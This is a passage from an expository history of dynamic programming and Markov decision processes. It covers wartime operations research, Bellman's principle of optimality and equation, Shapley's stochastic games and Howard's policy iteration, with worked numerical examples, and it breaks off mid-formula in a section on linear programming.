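# Bellman's dynamic programming and the operations research origins of the Markov decision process

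## Decisions made in stages: reservoirs, inventories and bombers, 1944 to 1951

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of someone who acts repeatedly in a system whose next state depends partly on chance and partly on those actions. Examples include a storekeeper reordering stock without knowing next week's sales and an engineer deciding how much water to release from a dam. The model grew out of work in the 1940s and 1950s, much of it for governments at war or preparing for war. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation under contract to the US Air Force, developed a common method for these decision problems and named it dynamic programming. Ronald Howard later added a practical algorithm, policy iteration. Several people had solved problems of this kind before the method had a name, and their solutions contained most of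 its parts.

### A storeroom with one shelf

Suppose a store stocks one kind of pump. Each Monday the storekeeper counts the pumps and may order more at 4 dollars each, and the order arrives at once. Each week, one customer asks for a pump with probability 1/2; otherwise nobody comes. If a customer finds the shelf empty, the store loses 20 dollars. The shelf starts empty, the store closes after two weeks, and leftover pumps are then worthless.

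The state is the number of pumps on the shelf on Monday, and the action is the number the storekeeper orders. The reward is the money gained in a week, with costs counted as negative. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, with one pump on the shelf and no order, the next Monday's count is one or zero, each with probability 1/2. The horizon, the number of stages over which rewards count, is two weeks.

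A storekeeper who must fix both orders in advance does best to buy two pumps, for 8 dollars. Buying only one costs 4 dollars and leaves a one-in-four chance that customers come in both weeks, so the expected cost is 4 + 5 = 9 dollars. If the storekeeper can instead check the shelf before each order and buy one pump whenever it is empty, the expected cost falls to 6 dollars, because the first pump costs 4 dollars and a second is needed only half the time. This rule is a policy, meaning it gives an action for each state. The fixed plan costs more because the storekeeper buys a second pump even when the first is still on the shelf. If sales were certain, the storekeeper could calculate every future count in advance, and the plan and the rule would lead to the same orders.

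The storekeeper can ignore last month's sales because the problem has the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not change the chances of what comes next. If busy weeks tended to follow busy weeks, the state would have to include last week's sales as well as the count. Over ten weeks, with a shelf that holds at most one pump, a policy needs 20 entries, one for each count in each week, while a list of instructions for every possible history of sales needs 1,023. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued that such problems become unmanageably large because too much information is demanded, when it is enough to know what to do now, in the current state.

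A discount factor is useful for a long horizon. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each stage until the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the rule above costs 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.80 dollars. Over an infinite horizon, discounting keeps the total finite.

### Water behind a dam

Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer, studied how to manage water stored in reservoirs. Judy Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, traces his method to the first months of the Second World War, when coal was very scarce in France. Each month, the managers of the electricity network could run water through the turbines to save coal immediately, or hold it back to save coal later. They had to choose without knowing future rainfall or demand for power. Massé developed the method in 1940 and published the full treatment in 1944. He called the problem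 the *jeu des réservoirs*, where *jeu* means both the working of the reservoirs and a game of chance.

Under Massé's rule, the manager releases water until the value of using one more unit this month equals the expected value of keeping it. The decision was hardest at the end of summer, because the autumn was wet in about three years out of four. Suppose an extra unit of stored water would spill over the dam in a wet autumn, and so be worth nothing, but would save 4 kilograms of coal in a dry one. Keeping it is then worth 1 kilogram of coal on average, so the manager should release it if it would save more than that today. A full or empty reservoir can prevent exact equality, and Massé used graphs to deal with those limits.

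The value of stored water is hard to calculate because it depends on how well the managers will use the water in later months. Massé worked backwards, assuming a value for water at some distant date and moving towards the present a month at a time. In each month an extra unit could either go through the turbines or be kept for the next month, for which he had already computed its value, and he averaged over the possible inflows. The more months he worked back through, the less the assumed final value mattered. For the inflows he could draw on Étienne Halphen, a colleague in the industry, who had found that a month's river flow depended on the previous month's flow but not on any earlier flows. In the terms used for the storeroom, the state is therefore the water level and the previous month's flow. Massé measured the water's value by the coal it replaced, and in 1944 he used no discount factor.

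### When to stop inspecting

An inspector who tests shells also decides in stages, but here the inspector's knowledge changes from one stage to the next. According to a lecture co-written by Coleman, the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis came across a problem of this kind at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime US government unit at Columbia University. The problem led the statistician Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis, in which the inspector decides after each item whether to accept the lot, reject it or test another, instead of testing a sample whose size is set in advance. Avoiding unnecessary tests saves shells when testing destroys them.

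Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, turned this into a general problem of choice, with a cost for each observation and a loss for each wrong action. In present-day notation, let b be the current probability that the lot is bad, R(b) the expected loss from the best immediate decision, and c the cost of one more observation. The least expected cost V(b) then satisfies

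V(b) = min { R(b), c + E[V(b′)] }

where b′ is the probability after the next observation and E stands for the average over what that observation may show. The unknown V is a whole function, which makes this a functional equation.

Suppose that either mistake costs 100 and an inspection costs 3. An inspector who is 98 percent sure should stop, because acting now costs 2 on average, while even a perfect test would cost 3. With two possible actions, the best procedure sets two limits on b, and the inspector keeps testing only while b lies between them. Blackwell and his co-authors solved this case explicitly for random sampling and a constant cost per observation. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, counts the paper among Blackwell's three cornerstone contributions because it set out the general structure of learning from data that arrive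 in sequence.

### The two-number inventory rule

In the summer of 1950, Kenneth Arrow, one of the three authors, applied the same thinking to a naval supply problem. The US Navy was stockpiling for a possible war with the Soviet Union, and according to a 1953 estimate cited by Klein, it had to keep records on more than three million kinds of item. At a logistics conference at RAND, Arrow and the economist Jacob Marschak, helped by the mathematician Theodore Harris, studied a rule that many businesses already followed. Under this rule, a business orders nothing until its stock falls to a level s or below, then orders enough to bring it up to a higher level S.

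Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, asked which S and s are best when demand is random. Let y be the stock before any order and F(x) the probability that one period's demand is x or less. Storage costs c per unit, an order costs K whatever its size, and running out brings a penalty P, again whatever the size of the shortage. The expected loss in a single period is

ℓ(y) = cy + P[1 − F(y)]  if y > s

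ℓ(y) = cS + P[1 − F(S)] + K  if y ≤ s

Let α be the discount factor and L(y) the expected total of all discounted losses, starting from stock y. Their recursion is

L(y) = ℓ(y) + α ∫₀^y L(y − x) dF(x) + α L(0)[1 − F(y)]  if y > s

L(y) = ℓ(y) + α ∫₀^S L(S − x) dF(x) + α L(0)[1 − F(S)]  if y ≤ s

The integral covers the demands that the stock can meet, each of which leaves a smaller stock for the next period. The term with L(0) covers demand that empties the store. L is a value function that gives the expected total loss, rather than reward, from each state under a given policy.

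The three authors solved the recursion for any fixed S and s, and only then looked for the pair that makes the loss smallest. They also let α approach 1, which turns the problem into one of minimising the average loss per period; with the sign reversed, this is what later work on MDPs calls the gain. For demand with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1, the average loss is

[K + cS + Pe^(−s) + c(S² − s²)/2] / (1 + S − s)

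They gave the best S for any chosen gap between the two numbers. Minimising the average loss over the gap as well gives S − s = √(2K/c) and s = ln(P/c) − ln(1 + S − s), if this s is positive. With c = 1, K = 8 and P = 100, the store should reorder when stock falls to about 3 periods' average demand and fill up to about 7, at an average loss of about 8 per period. A higher ordering cost K widens the gap, and a higher penalty P raises both numbers.

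Arrow and colleagues took the form of the two-number rule from practice and did not prove that it beats every other rule. They left the problem of finding the best order quantity without that restriction for later work. Herbert Scarf proved the rule optimal in 1960, under certain assumptions about costs. Arrow and colleagues' model also assumed immediate delivery and a known distribution of demand, and with discounting they minimised the loss only for a store that starts empty. In a footnote, they regretted learning of Massé's work too late to use it.

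### Two gold mines and one bomber

In Bellman's problem of the summer of 1951, someone owns two gold mines, A and B, and one fragile machine. A visit to mine A succeeds with probability p and brings up a fraction a of the gold there; otherwise the machine breaks for good and brings up nothing. For mine B, the probability is q and the fraction is b. With no given rule to tune, the owner must find the order of visits that yields the most gold, on average, before the machine breaks.

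Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, found the military original of Bellman's puzzle in RAND's archives. The machine stood for a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, when such bombs were scarce, and the mines stood for targets. Edward Quade was directing a RAND comparison of bomber types and plans for repeated strikes, and the puzzle was a version Bellman could publish. RAND's study gave no credit for a bomb that came down short of its target, which explains why a machine that breaks brings up no gold on that visit.

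Let f(x, y) be the most gold the owner can expect when A holds x and B holds y. Then

f(x, y) = max { p[ax + f((1 − a)x, y)], q[by + f(x, (1 − b)y)] }

The upper-case letters name the mines. On the right, the expression with p is the value of going to A now, and the expression with q is the value of going to B now, if the owner acts as well as possible afterwards. Bellman soon named this idea the principle of optimality. Unlike the inventory recursion, the equation includes the choice of action. It is an early case of what is now called the Bellman equation.

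A swap of two visits yields the solution. Going to A and then to B brings in pax + pqby on average. Going to B and then to A brings in qby + pqax. In both cases the machine survives with probability pq and the same gold remains in the ground, so everything after the two visits is worth the same and drops out of the comparison. A should come first if pax(1 − q) is larger than qby(1 − p), or, after division,

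pax / (1 − p) > qby / (1 − q)

The owner should therefore choose the mine with the larger ratio of expected immediate gain to the probability of losing the machine.

Suppose each mine holds 100 units of gold. At A the machine survives with probability 0.9 and extracts a fifth of the gold; at B it survives with probability 0.5 and extracts three fifths. The expected immediate gain is 30 at B and 18 at A. But A then B yields 18 + 0.9 × 30 = 45, while B then A yields 30 + 0.5 × 18 = 39. The ratio of expected gain to the probability of breakdown is 18/0.1 = 180 for A and 30/0.5 = 60 for B. Each successful visit cuts A's ratio by a fifth, to 144, 115, 92, 74 and then 59, so the machine should work A five times before it first goes to B. Following this rule until the machine breaks yields about 77 on average, compared with about 58 from always choosing the larger immediate gain.

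Comparing two visits does not by itself show which mine to choose in an endless sequence of visits. Bellman and Lehman (1953) supplied the missing argument in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*. Suppose the owner goes to B although A has the larger ratio. The visit lowers B's ratio further, so A's remains larger. An owner who kept choosing B would eventually have almost nothing left there to mine, so the best policy must turn to A at some point. Swapping that visit with the visit to B just before it would have brought in more. The argument needs an unlimited horizon. If the owner in the example has time for only one visit, B is the right choice.

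Klein writes that Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro, two of Bellman's colleagues at RAND, found a case with three mines in which the rule fails. The number of mines alone cannot explain the failure, because Bellman and Lehman extended the rule to any number of separate mines. Bellman wrote only that the counterexample shows the rule failing in more complicated decision processes. The reason may be a third choice that works both mines in the same operation, a problem that Bellman and Lehman also studied. The size of each haul then depends on which operation came before it, and the comparison no longer splits into one ratio for each choice. Bellman had hoped that simple cases would reveal a principle he could carry over to harder ones, and he was able to carry over the functional equation but not the ratio.

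## Bellman's principle of optimality and the first Markov decision processes, 1952 to 1957

Bellman had already named his method "dynamic programming" when he gave up a tenured post at Stanford in 1952 to work full-time at RAND. His autobiography, in a passage reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002), dates the choice to the autumn of 1950. RAND depended on Air Force money, and Bellman recalled that Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, flew into a rage at the word "research". "Programming" was safe because the armed forces used it for drawing up plans and schedules, and Bellman thought nobody could use "dynamic" as an insult.

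The dates in Bellman's story do not fit. Conversable Economist's *Why is it called dynamic programming* (2022) identifies the secretary as Charles Wilson, who took office only in January 1953. George Marshall held the post in the autumn of 1950, and Klein dates Bellman's first public paper on dynamic programming to June 1952, before Wilson's term. Harold Kushner, a control theorist whose office was next to Bellman's in the summer of 1965, gave two other versions in a 2004 speech, which the American Automatic Control Council (AACC) reprints on its page for the *Richard E. Bellman Control Heritage Award*. In one, the official was an Assistant Secretary of the Air Force, which resolves the conflict in dates. The other came from Bellman, who told Kushner he had wanted to upstage linear programming, his colleague George Dantzig's planning method. Kushner thought both motives might be true. Bellman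 wrote his autobiography some thirty years after the event, and he may have attached a later secretary's name to a real worry about his sponsors.

### The principle and the equation

Within months of the 1952 paper, Bellman named the step he kept using to derive his equations the "principle of optimality". Under this principle, after any first action, the remaining actions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state reached. Rufus Isaacs, also at RAND, had a similar rule for contests between two opponents and called it the "tenet of transition", according to another speech on the AACC page.

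Suppose first that chance plays no part, so that action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and leads to a known state s′. Let Vₙ(s) be the largest total reward the decision maker can collect from s with n stages left. After the first action, n − 1 stages remain, starting from s′. No continuation earns more than Vₙ₋₁(s′), and the best one earns exactly that. Therefore

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Vₙ₋₁(s′) }

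with V₀(s) = 0, since no stages bring no reward. If the next state depends on chance, the decision maker can only maximise an average. With p(s′ | s, a) for the transition probability, and the sum taken over all next states, the equation becomes

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′) }

This is the Bellman equation for a finite horizon. It relies on the Markov property, because otherwise the value of continuing from s′ would also depend on how the system got there.

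Consider a machine that is in good or bad order each morning. In good order it earns 10 that day, and it is in good order the next morning with probability 0.8. In bad order, the owner can patch it and run it, which earns 4 and gives a probability of 0.2 that it will be in good order the next morning. An overhaul earns nothing that day but raises the probability to 0.8. Working backwards from the last day gives these expected totals:

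| Days left | Good order | Bad order, patch now | Bad order, overhaul now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 26.88 | 15.12 | 16.88 |
| 4 | 34.88 | 22.88 | 24.88 |

Each row uses only the best values from the row above it. The owner should patch when one or two days remain and overhaul when three or more remain.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 100 states, ten actions, 20 stages and deterministic transitions, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions from each starting state, but the recursion evaluates only 20 × 100 × 10 = 20,000 combinations of stage, state and action. If transitions are random, a full plan needs an action for every state at every stage, so there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible policies. The recursion still evaluates 20,000 combinations, though each requires an average over up to 100 next states.

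Over an infinite horizon there is no last day to start from. But after one stage the decision maker faces an infinite horizon again, so the number of stages drops out. With a discount factor α, the equation is

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + α Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The unknown V now appears on both sides of the equation. One way to find it is value iteration, which starts with any estimate of V, substitutes it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the new estimate and repeats. If an estimate is wrong by at most e in every state, the next is wrong by at most αe, because averaging and taking the largest value cannot increase an error. For the machine with α = 0.9, the true values are 82 in good order and 72 in bad. If the first estimate is zero in both states, value iteration brings the error below 1 within 42 rounds.

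Bellman noted that any one optimal policy determines the value function, and that the value function determines all the optimal policies. Given the values 82 and 72, the owner can compare an overhaul, worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 72) = 72, with a patch, worth 70.6. Given the policy "always overhaul", the owner can solve two linear equations to get 82 and 72. Bellman could therefore approximate either the policy or the values, and he suggested that improving a guess at the policy might be wiser.

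### When the principle fails

Oliver Gross, a mathematician who worked with Bellman at RAND, objected that the principle was not rigorous. "Of course not. It's not even precise," Bellman replied, according to the excerpts that Dreyfus published. He thought a good principle should guide the intuition. The short argument above proves the principle for sums of rewards, but Gross had a point because Bellman's wording did not restrict it to sums.

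Suppose the score in a two-stage process is the product of the two rewards. The decision maker can freely choose −2 or 1 as the first reward and −5 or 3 as the second. The best score is (−2) × (−5) = 10. A backward recursion keeps the larger second reward, 3, then compares −2 × 3 = −6 with 1 × 3 = 3 and returns 3. It misses the best score because it discards −5, which is the worse second reward after 1 but the better one after −2, since multiplying by a negative number reverses the order.

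The recursion works once the state includes the running product. With a running product of −2, the best second reward is −5, for a score of 10. With a running product of 1, the best second reward is 3, for a score of 3. The first choice should therefore be −2. Bellman's general equation of 1954 already suited this approach because it counted only a reward that depends on the final state, so anything earlier that affects the score has to be part of the state.

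Later authors worked out when the shorter recursion is valid. In 1964 L. G. Mitten gave a general condition, that a better continuation must never make the total worse. Sums of rewards meet this condition, and so do expected sums, since probabilities are never negative. In 1967 Eric Denardo combined it, for infinite horizons, with the requirement that each round of value iteration shrink errors by a fixed factor. Also in 1967, Richard Karp and Michael Held started from problems of finding the best sequence of actions, with no states specified, and studied when a finite set of states can represent such a problem so that the recursion is valid.

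Even under Mitten's condition, Bellman's "must" can be too strong. If the score is a product of nonnegative rewards and the first reward has to be 0, every plan scores 0 however it continues, so an optimal plan may include poor later decisions. The recursion still returns the correct optimal score.

### Continuous time and feedback

In the same 1954 paper, Bellman let the stages shrink until the decision maker acts at every instant. Let x be the state and y the action, with dx/dt = G(x, y), and let F(x, y) be the rate at which reward comes in. Let f(c, T) be the largest total reward from state c with time T left. Over a short time S, an action v earns about F(c, v)S and moves the state to about c + G(c, v)S. The principle of optimality then gives

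f(c, T + S) ≈ maxᵥ { F(c, v)S + f(c + G(c, v)S, T) }

The last term is approximately f(c, T) + G(c, v)S ∂f/∂c. After subtracting f(c, T) from both sides, dividing by S and letting S go to zero, one obtains

∂f/∂T = maxᵥ { F(c, v) + G(c, v) ∂f/∂c }

Engineers now call this the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, because it extends an equation William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi developed for mechanics in the nineteenth century. Bellman used it to recover the Euler equation, the standard condition for a best curve in the calculus of variations. His derivation was only formal, since he assumed that a best action exists and that f is smooth enough to differentiate. He left out continuous problems with chance because he thought they raised conceptual questions that were not fully settled. In his speech on the AACC page, Kushner names the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and the work of Constantin Carathéodory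 as related ideas in the calculus of variations, and adds that the overlap led to conflicts with specialists in that field.

A small example shows how the equation works. A factory produces x a year. Its owner can reinvest any amount y between 0 and x, which raises annual output at the rate y, and keeps the remaining x − y. The equation becomes

∂f/∂T = max { c − v + v ∂f/∂c }, with v between 0 and c

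The owner should invest everything while an extra unit of annual output is worth more than 1 over the time left, and nothing once it is worth less. Without further investment, an extra unit is worth T when T years remain, so the owner should stop investing when one year remains. With three years left, this policy yields about 7.4 times the initial annual output, while never investing yields 3 times. The best action here is always at one end of its range, where the usual Euler condition need not hold. In the Bellman equation, the limits on y only narrow the range of the maximization.

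The classical approach produces a path, in this case a list of amounts to invest at each moment. If a fire halves output after a year, following the list would mean investing twice what the factory produces, but the policy "invest everything until one year remains" still works. A policy suits control better than a precomputed path because disturbances push a real system off its path, and a feedback controller, such as a thermostat, measures the current state and responds to it. In the passages that Dreyfus reprinted, Bellman wrote that he had built dynamic programming for problems with chance and only slowly saw that control engineers needed policies too, which he thought he should have noticed several years earlier.

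Klein also describes a computational advantage of dynamic programming. The classical equations often have conditions at both ends of the path, and satisfying both can take repeated trial and error. Dynamic programming instead uses a recursion that runs in one direction and finds the best continuation from every state, including states the best path never visits.

### The curse of dimensionality

Computing an answer for every state takes much more work when the state consists of several numbers. In his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, Bellman called this problem the "curse of dimensionality". Suppose a computer stores the value function on a grid with 100 values for each variable. One variable needs 100 entries, two need 10,000 and three need a million. With six variables, such as the position and velocity of an aircraft in three dimensions, the table has a trillion entries. A computer that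 handles a million states a second needs more than eleven days for one pass through the table, and more than three years if there is a seventh variable.

With dynamic programming, the work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of stages, but it still multiplies with every new state variable. The fix for products of rewards also multiplies the work, because it adds the running product as a state variable.

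### A machine with several parts that fail

*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957), the paper that gave Markov decision processes their name, grew out of a maintenance problem. A machine makes one item at a time and has k possible sources of failure. Each source may cause a breakdown or a hidden fault that spoils the item, with probabilities that depend on how many items the machine has made since someone last examined that source. The operator can inspect a source before anything goes wrong or wait for a defective item. Once one appears, the operator can repair only the immediate cause, examine other parts as well, or replace parts without inspection. The aim is to minimize the expected cost per item, including the costs of inspections, repairs, defective items and breakdowns.

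The state is the list (n₁, …, nₖ) of items produced since each source was last examined. Six sources with counts from 0 to 99 give a trillion states, as many as in the grid above. For the general theory, Bellman assumed a finite number of states and numbered them. He then used the finite-horizon Bellman equation without a discount factor to study how the total reward Vₙ(s) behaves as the number of stages n grows.

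His theorem requires that, under every action, the transition probability from each state to each state be at least some d greater than zero. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and that every policy earns a positive reward in at least one state. Then Vₙ(s) grows like nr, where r is the largest gain any stationary policy can achieve and is the same for every starting state.

The two-state machine satisfies these conditions with d = 0.2. From three days onwards, each further day adds exactly 8 to both values, so r = 8. The expected total is 8n + 2.88 from good order and 8n − 7.12 from bad. Starting in good order adds 10 to the expected total, however long the horizon, but does not change the rate of growth.

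Bellman's proof first finds r and a number x(s) for each state that satisfy

r + x(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s′) }

For the machine, r = 8, and x is 10 when it is in good order and 0 when it is in bad order. Bellman took r and x from the stationary policy with the largest gain. If another action did better in some state than the equation allows, a policy that used it there would benefit whatever the starting state, because every state leads to that one with probability at least d at each stage. The policy's gain would then exceed r, which contradicts the choice of r as the largest gain. He then substituted the equation into the recursion and showed, stage by stage, that Vₙ(s) stays within a fixed distance k of nr + x(s).

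Bellman concluded that the best policy becomes stationary as the horizon grows. This is true of the two-state machine, where an overhaul is best whenever at least three days remain. However, his inequalities do not prove it in general, because they allow Vₙ(s) − nr to keep varying within the band.

The theorem fails if the system splits into parts with no way to move between them. Suppose a firm has two sheds, and the state records which shed a worker is in and the condition of the machine there. If the worker can never change sheds, and the best gain is 8 a day in one and 3 in the other, the total gain over n days grows like 8n or 3n depending on where the worker starts, so no single r fits both cases. Bellman described this as treating two independent systems arbitrarily as one.

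The inspection problem does not meet the condition on d. A count can rise by one or return to zero, but it cannot jump from 3 to 17, so many transitions have probability zero. Bellman noted that weaker conditions would be enough, such as requiring every state to be reachable from every other with probability at least d over some fixed number of stages.

### Shapley's stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley, then at Princeton, had published a closely related theory four years earlier in *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953). His model has two opponents instead of one decision maker. In each state, both choose an action at the same time, and the pair of actions determines the payment from one player to the other and the probability of each possible next state. The game ends after each stage with probability at least s > 0, whatever the players choose. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call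 Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game.

The chance of ending does the work of a discount factor. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, goes through the proof. If no single payment exceeds M, the expected total is at most

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s

The value of each state satisfies an equation like Bellman's, with the maximum replaced by the value of a one-round game between the two players. Each iteration multiplies the error by at most 1 − s, so the equation has exactly one solution. Both players also have optimal stationary strategies, although these may require choosing actions at random.

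If the second player has only one action in every state, the one-round game is just a choice of the largest amount. If the chance s of ending is also the same everywhere, the result is the discounted Bellman equation with α = 1 − s. The two-state machine has the values 82 and 72 whether its owner discounts at 0.9 or expects it to break down permanently with probability 0.1 after each day. Shapley's theorem therefore already covered discounted Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Bellman cited a recent paper of Shapley's in 1954, but only in connection with games.

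Bellman's 1957 theorem covers the case s = 0, which Shapley's proof does not. As s approaches zero, the bound M/s grows without limit, and at s = 0 the iteration is no longer guaranteed to shrink errors. But Shapley's proof does not require the states to be connected. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady 8 a day in one shed is worth 80 and a steady 3 a day in the other is worth 30, and both values satisfy the same equation. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later extended the theory to play that never ends, with Markov decision processes as the special case in which one player has no influence.

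Without discounting, finding the best stationary policy remained hard in practice. Bellman defined r as the largest gain over all stationary policies. A system with 100 states and ten actions in each state has 10¹⁰⁰ such policies. Running his recursion for many stages gives an estimate of r, but the theorem included no rule for when to stop.

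## Howard's policy iteration, from 1958 to the lower bounds of 2026

Many systems have no last stage. A taxi driver or a factory manager expects to carry on for years and wants one rule to follow throughout. Value iteration works without an end date, but it generally reaches the exact answer only in the limit. With discounting, it slows down as the discount factor approaches 1. For the machine that its owner patches or overhauls, bringing the error below 1 takes 42 rounds with a factor of 0.9 and 666 with a factor of 0.99.

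Without discounting, the totals grow forever, and even their growth per stage may not settle down. Suppose a machine alternately earns 2 one day and nothing the next, so that its gain is 1. Over one, two, three and four days it earns 2, 2, 4 and 4 if it starts on a paying day, and 0, 2, 2 and 4 if it starts on an idle one. In every round of value iteration, one total rises by 2 and the other stays the same, however long the calculation runs.

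Howard (1958) introduced policy iteration in *Studies in discrete dynamic programming*, his doctoral thesis at MIT under Philip Morse, and presented it to a wider audience in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. The algorithm calculates exactly what a policy earns in the long run, then uses the result to find a better one.

### Evaluating and improving a policy

Over a large number of stages n, a fixed policy earns about ng + v(s) from state s, where g is its gain and v(s) reflects the advantage of starting in s. The first stage earns r(s, a), and the remaining stages earn about (n − 1)g + v(s′) from the next state s′. Therefore

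g + v(s) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where a is the action the policy takes in s. Bellman's 1957 theorem on average reward used this equation with a maximum over actions. Howard fixed the policy first, which makes the equations linear. With N states there are N equations and N + 1 unknowns, because adding the same number to every v(s) changes nothing. Howard sets v to zero in one state and solves for the others, which he calls relative values. For the alternating machine, with v = 0 on idle days, the equations are g + v = 2 and g = v, so g = 1.

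As Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, describes it, the full cycle is:

1. Start with any policy, for example the one that earns the most immediately in each state.
2. Solve the linear equations for its gain and relative values.
3. In each state, compute r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every action, and switch to the action with the largest result. Keep the old action unless another is strictly better.
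4. Stop if no action has changed. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new policy.

Howard calls the expression in step 3 the test quantity. For the old action it equals g + v(s). Let d(s) ≥ 0 be the amount by which the new action exceeds this, and let π(s) be the share of time that the new policy spends in state s in the long run. Averaging the test quantities of the new policy with these weights gives

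(new gain) + Σ π(s) v(s) = (old gain) + Σ π(s) v(s) + Σ π(s) d(s)

The sums with v cancel because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. The gain therefore rises by the average of d(s), which cannot be negative.

If the improvements all lie in states that the new policy eventually leaves for good, the gain stays the same and relative values rise instead. Zhong and Ye (2026) prove this for deterministic systems in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. The method never returns to an earlier policy, and there are finitely many policies, so it must end. When it does, no action in any state beats the current one, and the same averaging shows that no other policy has a larger gain.

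This version assumes that each policy has a single gain, whatever the starting state. If the system can split into separate parts, like the two sheds with no door between them, the algorithm computes a gain for every state. The improvement step first looks for actions that lead to states with a higher gain, and uses the test quantity only to break ties.

With a discount factor α, the evaluation step solves v(s) = r(s, a) + α Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′), which has exactly one solution. Howard points out that a single policy gives the highest value in every state.

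### The taxi driver

Howard's best-known example is a taxi driver who serves three towns. After each trip the driver can cruise the streets, go to a taxi stand or wait for a radio call, but radio calls do not reach town B, so there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 policies. The data in the first four columns below are from Bricker's *MDP* (2001). The last three columns show the test quantities in each round, with the largest for each town in bold.

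| Town | Action | Mean profit | Chance that the trip ends in A, B, C | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cruise | 8 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | **10.53** | 9.27 | 10.58 |
| A | Stand | 2.75 | 1/16, 3/4, 3/16 | 8.43 | **12.14** | **12.17** |
| A | Radio | 4.25 | 1/4, 1/8, 5/8 | 5.52 | 4.89 | 5.54 |
| B | Cruise | 16 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 16.67 | 14.06 | 15.41 |
| B | Stand | 15 | 1/16, 7/8, 1/16 | **21.62** | **26.00** | **26.00** |
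| C | Cruise | 7 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 9.20 | 9.24 | 9.87 |
| C | Stand | 4 | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 | **9.77** | **13.15** | **13.34** |
| C | Radio | 4.5 | 3/4, 1/16, 3/16 | 5.97 | 2.39 | 4.41 |

Cruising earns the most on the next trip in every town, so the driver starts with that policy. With v(C) = 0, the equations are

g + v(A) = 8 + v(A)/2 + v(B)/4

g + v(B) = 16 + v(A)/2

g = 7 + v(A)/4 + v(B)/4

The solution is g = 9.20, v(A) = 1.33 and v(B) = 7.47. Being in B is worth 7.47 more than being in C, and most passengers at the stands want to go to B. In B, for example, going to the stand scores 15 + 1.33/16 + 7.47 × 7/8 = 21.62, while cruising scores 16.67. The driver switches to the stand in B and C but still cruises in A.

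The new policy gains 13.15 per trip, with relative values of −3.88 in A and 12.85 in B. The test quantity rose by 4.95 in B and 0.57 in C. Under the new policy, 78.8 percent of trips start in B and 9.1 percent in C, so the formula above gives an increase in gain of 0.788 × 4.95 + 0.091 × 0.57 = 3.95, which matches the actual increase.

Town B is now worth so much more than the others that the stand is also better in A, although it earns 5.25 less on the next trip. Using the stand everywhere earns an average of 13.34 per trip. A third comparison changes nothing, so this policy is optimal. The driver has evaluated three of the 18 policies. Howard's example counts profit per trip and ignores how long each trip takes.

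Value iteration passes through the same three policies. With one trip left, the driver should cruise everywhere; with two left, he should cruise only in A; and with three or more, he should use the stand everywhere. But after three rounds, the calculation does not yet show that the policy has settled. Going from two trips to three raises the expected total by 11.91 in A and 13.48 in B, and the best gain could lie anywhere between these numbers. In Bricker's run, the smallest and largest increases agree to four decimal places after seven rounds.

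### Approximation in policy space

Bellman had come close to this algorithm in 1954 with a technique he called "approximation in policy space". His example was a sum of money x that an investor repeatedly divides between two uses. Putting y into the first use returns g(y) and leaves ay for the next stage, while putting x − y into the second returns h(x − y) and leaves b(x − y). Bellman began with a simple policy, to put everything into the second use for ever. Its value satisfies f₀(x) = h(x) + f₀(bx). He then computed

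f₁(x) = max { g(y) + h(x − y) + f₀(ay + b(x − y)) }, with y between 0 and x

and put f₁ back into the right-hand side to get f₂, and so on. Each function is at least as large as the one before, which Bellman considered the main theoretical advantage of starting from a policy.

Bellman's f₁ is the value of making the best choice once and then going back to the original policy, whereas Howard's method computes the value of using the improved policy from then on.

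With a discount factor of 0.9, always patching the machine is worth 76.5 in good order and 63.5 in bad order. Given these values, an overhaul in bad order is worth 66.5, so both methods switch to overhauls. Howard's method then computes the exact values, 82 and 72, in one step. Bellman's method has 76.5 and 66.5 at this stage and closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each round, so it needs another 17 rounds to come within 1 of the exact values.

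Evaluating a policy exactly requires solving as many equations as there are states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that people often apply the equation for the current policy a few times instead of solving it. This method, called modified policy iteration, falls between value iteration and policy iteration.

### A linear program

In 1960 François d'Epenoux, Alan Manne and Guy de Ghellinck showed that Dantzig's linear programming could solve the same problems. Manne and de Ghellinck treated average reward. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of stages in which the system is in state s and the decision maker takes action a. The program is to maximize

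Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

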